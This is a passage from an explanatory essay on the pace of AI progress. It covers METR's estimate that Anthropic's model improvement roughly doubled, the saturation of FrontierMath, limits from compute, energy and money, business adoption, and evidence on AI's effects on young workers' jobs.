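Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one index and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models arrived at about that time. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four separate measures and found it in three. In those three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems,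 grew at a steady rate.

In late 2026 METR also examined unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

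The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. The margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models are.

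METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

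The figure of two is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said publicly that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

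Much of this uncertainty makes little difference, though, to whether progress has levelled off. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, means that Anthropic's progress had not slowed. METR also saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the absence of clear bottlenecks much more weight and infers that AI could be improving itself with little human help within a year. That goes well beyond METR's findings, since Anthropic's staff said AI was still mainly assisting them.

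### A mathematics test that ran out of questions

FrontierMath shows how quickly a hard test can become useless for detecting progress. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the set saturated.

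The ratio of right to wrong answers on Tier 4 rose from about 0.05 to 41 in fourteen months, which is between nine and ten doublings. This figure is approximate because the problems were revised. If Tier 4 scores stay flat from now on, it will only be because they are already close to the maximum.

### The case for extrapolating

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, argued for extending the trend in AI progress in a short, widely read piece, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). He compared attitudes to AI with the first weeks of the coronavirus epidemic, when many people saw that case numbers were low and ignored how fast they were doubling. He argued that people likewise see today's models make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the work, although a few years earlier it could hardly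 write a program.

He relied on two sources. One was METR's time horizon. The other was GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of other professionals without knowing which is which. The best model of the time came close to an even result. Schrittwieser thought it would be very surprising if such consistent growth suddenly stopped, and made three forecasts:

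- By the middle of 2026, models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts in many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models would often outperform experts on many tasks.

The first forecast has done well on METR's measure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour horizon in February 2026, several months early. But that was at 50 percent reliability, and even Mythos managed only about three hours at 80 percent. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's job. People who want a system they can leave unsupervised can reasonably say it is still some way off.

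The comparison with an epidemic is a good reply to people who judge a trend by its present level. It is a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue, because epidemics run out of people to infect. For AI, the corresponding question is how long companies can keep increasing the resources they put into it.

### Computing power, energy, data and money

Epoch AI has studied these limits in the most detail. In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), its researcher David Owen concluded that the growth in computing power could probably continue until 2030. By then the largest training projects would need gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Owen expected that getting enough power, chips and data would remain difficult but manageable. Companies may run short of new human writing, but they can also train models on text that other models produce and on problems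 whose answers a computer can check.

The limits have become more pressing since then. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. It reported that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were already holding back construction. Planned projects in places like Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than local grids can supply. The agency has underestimated the growth of a technology before, as with solar power, but here it is reporting delays that builders already face.

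Money may be the first limit on AI progress. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. At that rate of increase, they would spend over $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US annual GDP. Investors would have to see very large revenues before then.

Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The combined rate could rise like this even if no company's growth sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue grows. The example below illustrates this with invented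 figures.

| Year | Company growing 3-fold | Company growing 10-fold | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

Neither company's growth is accelerating. Whether AI companies can keep paying for more computing power depends heavily on whether the faster-growing of the two can keep up its pace now that it is large, and companies rarely grow tenfold a year for long.

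A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. It started as a tiny share of training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. After four years it uses 39 percent of the total, and a year later it would need nearly all of it. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected AI progress to slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. By October, METR's figures from Anthropic did not show this slowdown, though the forecast period is not over.

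AI could offset these limits by finding better methods itself. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. These results are compatible with METR's finding, since a model can greatly speed up researchers without coming up with ideas as good as their best. But if progress depends on a major new method every few years, as Ge and colleagues argue, people may still have to invent it.

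These limits make it likely that spending will grow more slowly around the end of the decade, which would probably slow progress, but they don't imply a particular ceiling. By then the models will have improved for several more years. Someone who expects a plateau before large effects has to argue either that the limits will take effect much sooner or that the models of 2029 will still not be capable enough to have them.

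### Use by businesses

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 percent. The bureau counts firms, so a company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. In Gallup's survey of employees for the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it every day.

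In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than the year before. Managers can only estimate such effects, and a firm that passes its savings on to customers may see no change in profit. Even so, the flat figure contrasts sharply with how much the models changed over the same period. It fits the slow diffusion that "AI as Normal Technology" predicts, and the early years of factory electrification.

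One would expect AI to affect programming early, because programming is the work that most resembles the tasks in METR's test. In a METR experiment from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Newer data in METR's February 2026 progress report suggest that AI now speeds programmers up. If so, models passed the threshold for saving programmers time within about a year, while their abilities were still growing.

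### Jobs for young people

Three studies from 2026 compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks with jobs in which it can do few.

| Country | Study | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers |
| France | Banque de France, October 2026 | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022; total headcount did not visibly fall |
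| Canada | Statistics Canada, 2026 | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

For a 2025 version of the American study, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records covering millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared young and older workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and allowed for the possibility that some firms were doing badly for other reasons. The relative decline for the youngest workers in that version was 13 percent. If that figure is comparable with the later one, the gap is growing. The study found no general loss of jobs.

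The timing makes it hard to be sure that AI is the cause. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just after interest rates had risen steeply and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Those companies employ many young people in exposed jobs, so they would probably have cut back on such hiring even without AI. Allowing for conditions at each firm only partly solves this problem, because a firm may cut its software staff more than its sales staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The Canadian result shows why the comparison group matters. Youth hiring there fell in exposed jobs but also in other jobs, so a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs might have blamed AI.

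The French combination of less hiring and a stable headcount is what one would expect at an early stage, whatever the cause. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 100 might leave and 100 join each year, with young people making up half of those who join. If employers then hire a fifth fewer young people, the occupation shrinks by 10 workers, or 1 percent, in the first year. That change would be hard to notice in the total headcount, although young people looking for a first job would notice the drop in hiring.

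National figures show no large displacement of workers by AI so far. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count is rough, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was a cause. Goldman also estimated that there were 319,000 more construction jobs connected with data centres than the trend implied. The number of those jobs would fall if investment in data centres slowed, even if AI models kept improving.

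### The order of events so far

The effects that have clearly appeared fit the second of the four orders, in which a trend crosses a threshold while it is still growing. These include help with programming and, by Jones's account, Claude taking over questions from his colleagues. They also include effects on security. In October 2026 researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, and organisations including the BBC temporarily restricted access to their sites while installing the fixes. The gap in youth employment also fits this order if AI is causing it.

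For larger effects, such as a big rise in productivity or the loss of a large share of office jobs, the order is not yet known. If progress stopped at today's level, the third order would be the most likely for at least some of these effects, because most firms have barely begun to reorganise around the models they already have. The first order remains possible for effects that require much more reliable systems than today's. The data on profits and jobs are not yet enough to tell these cases apart.

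The fourth order, in which people stop a trend because they fear its effects, has become a practical possibility. Scripps News reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down improving their models so that safety measures could catch up. METR was examining Anthropic's data at the time and found progress at about twice the earlier rate.
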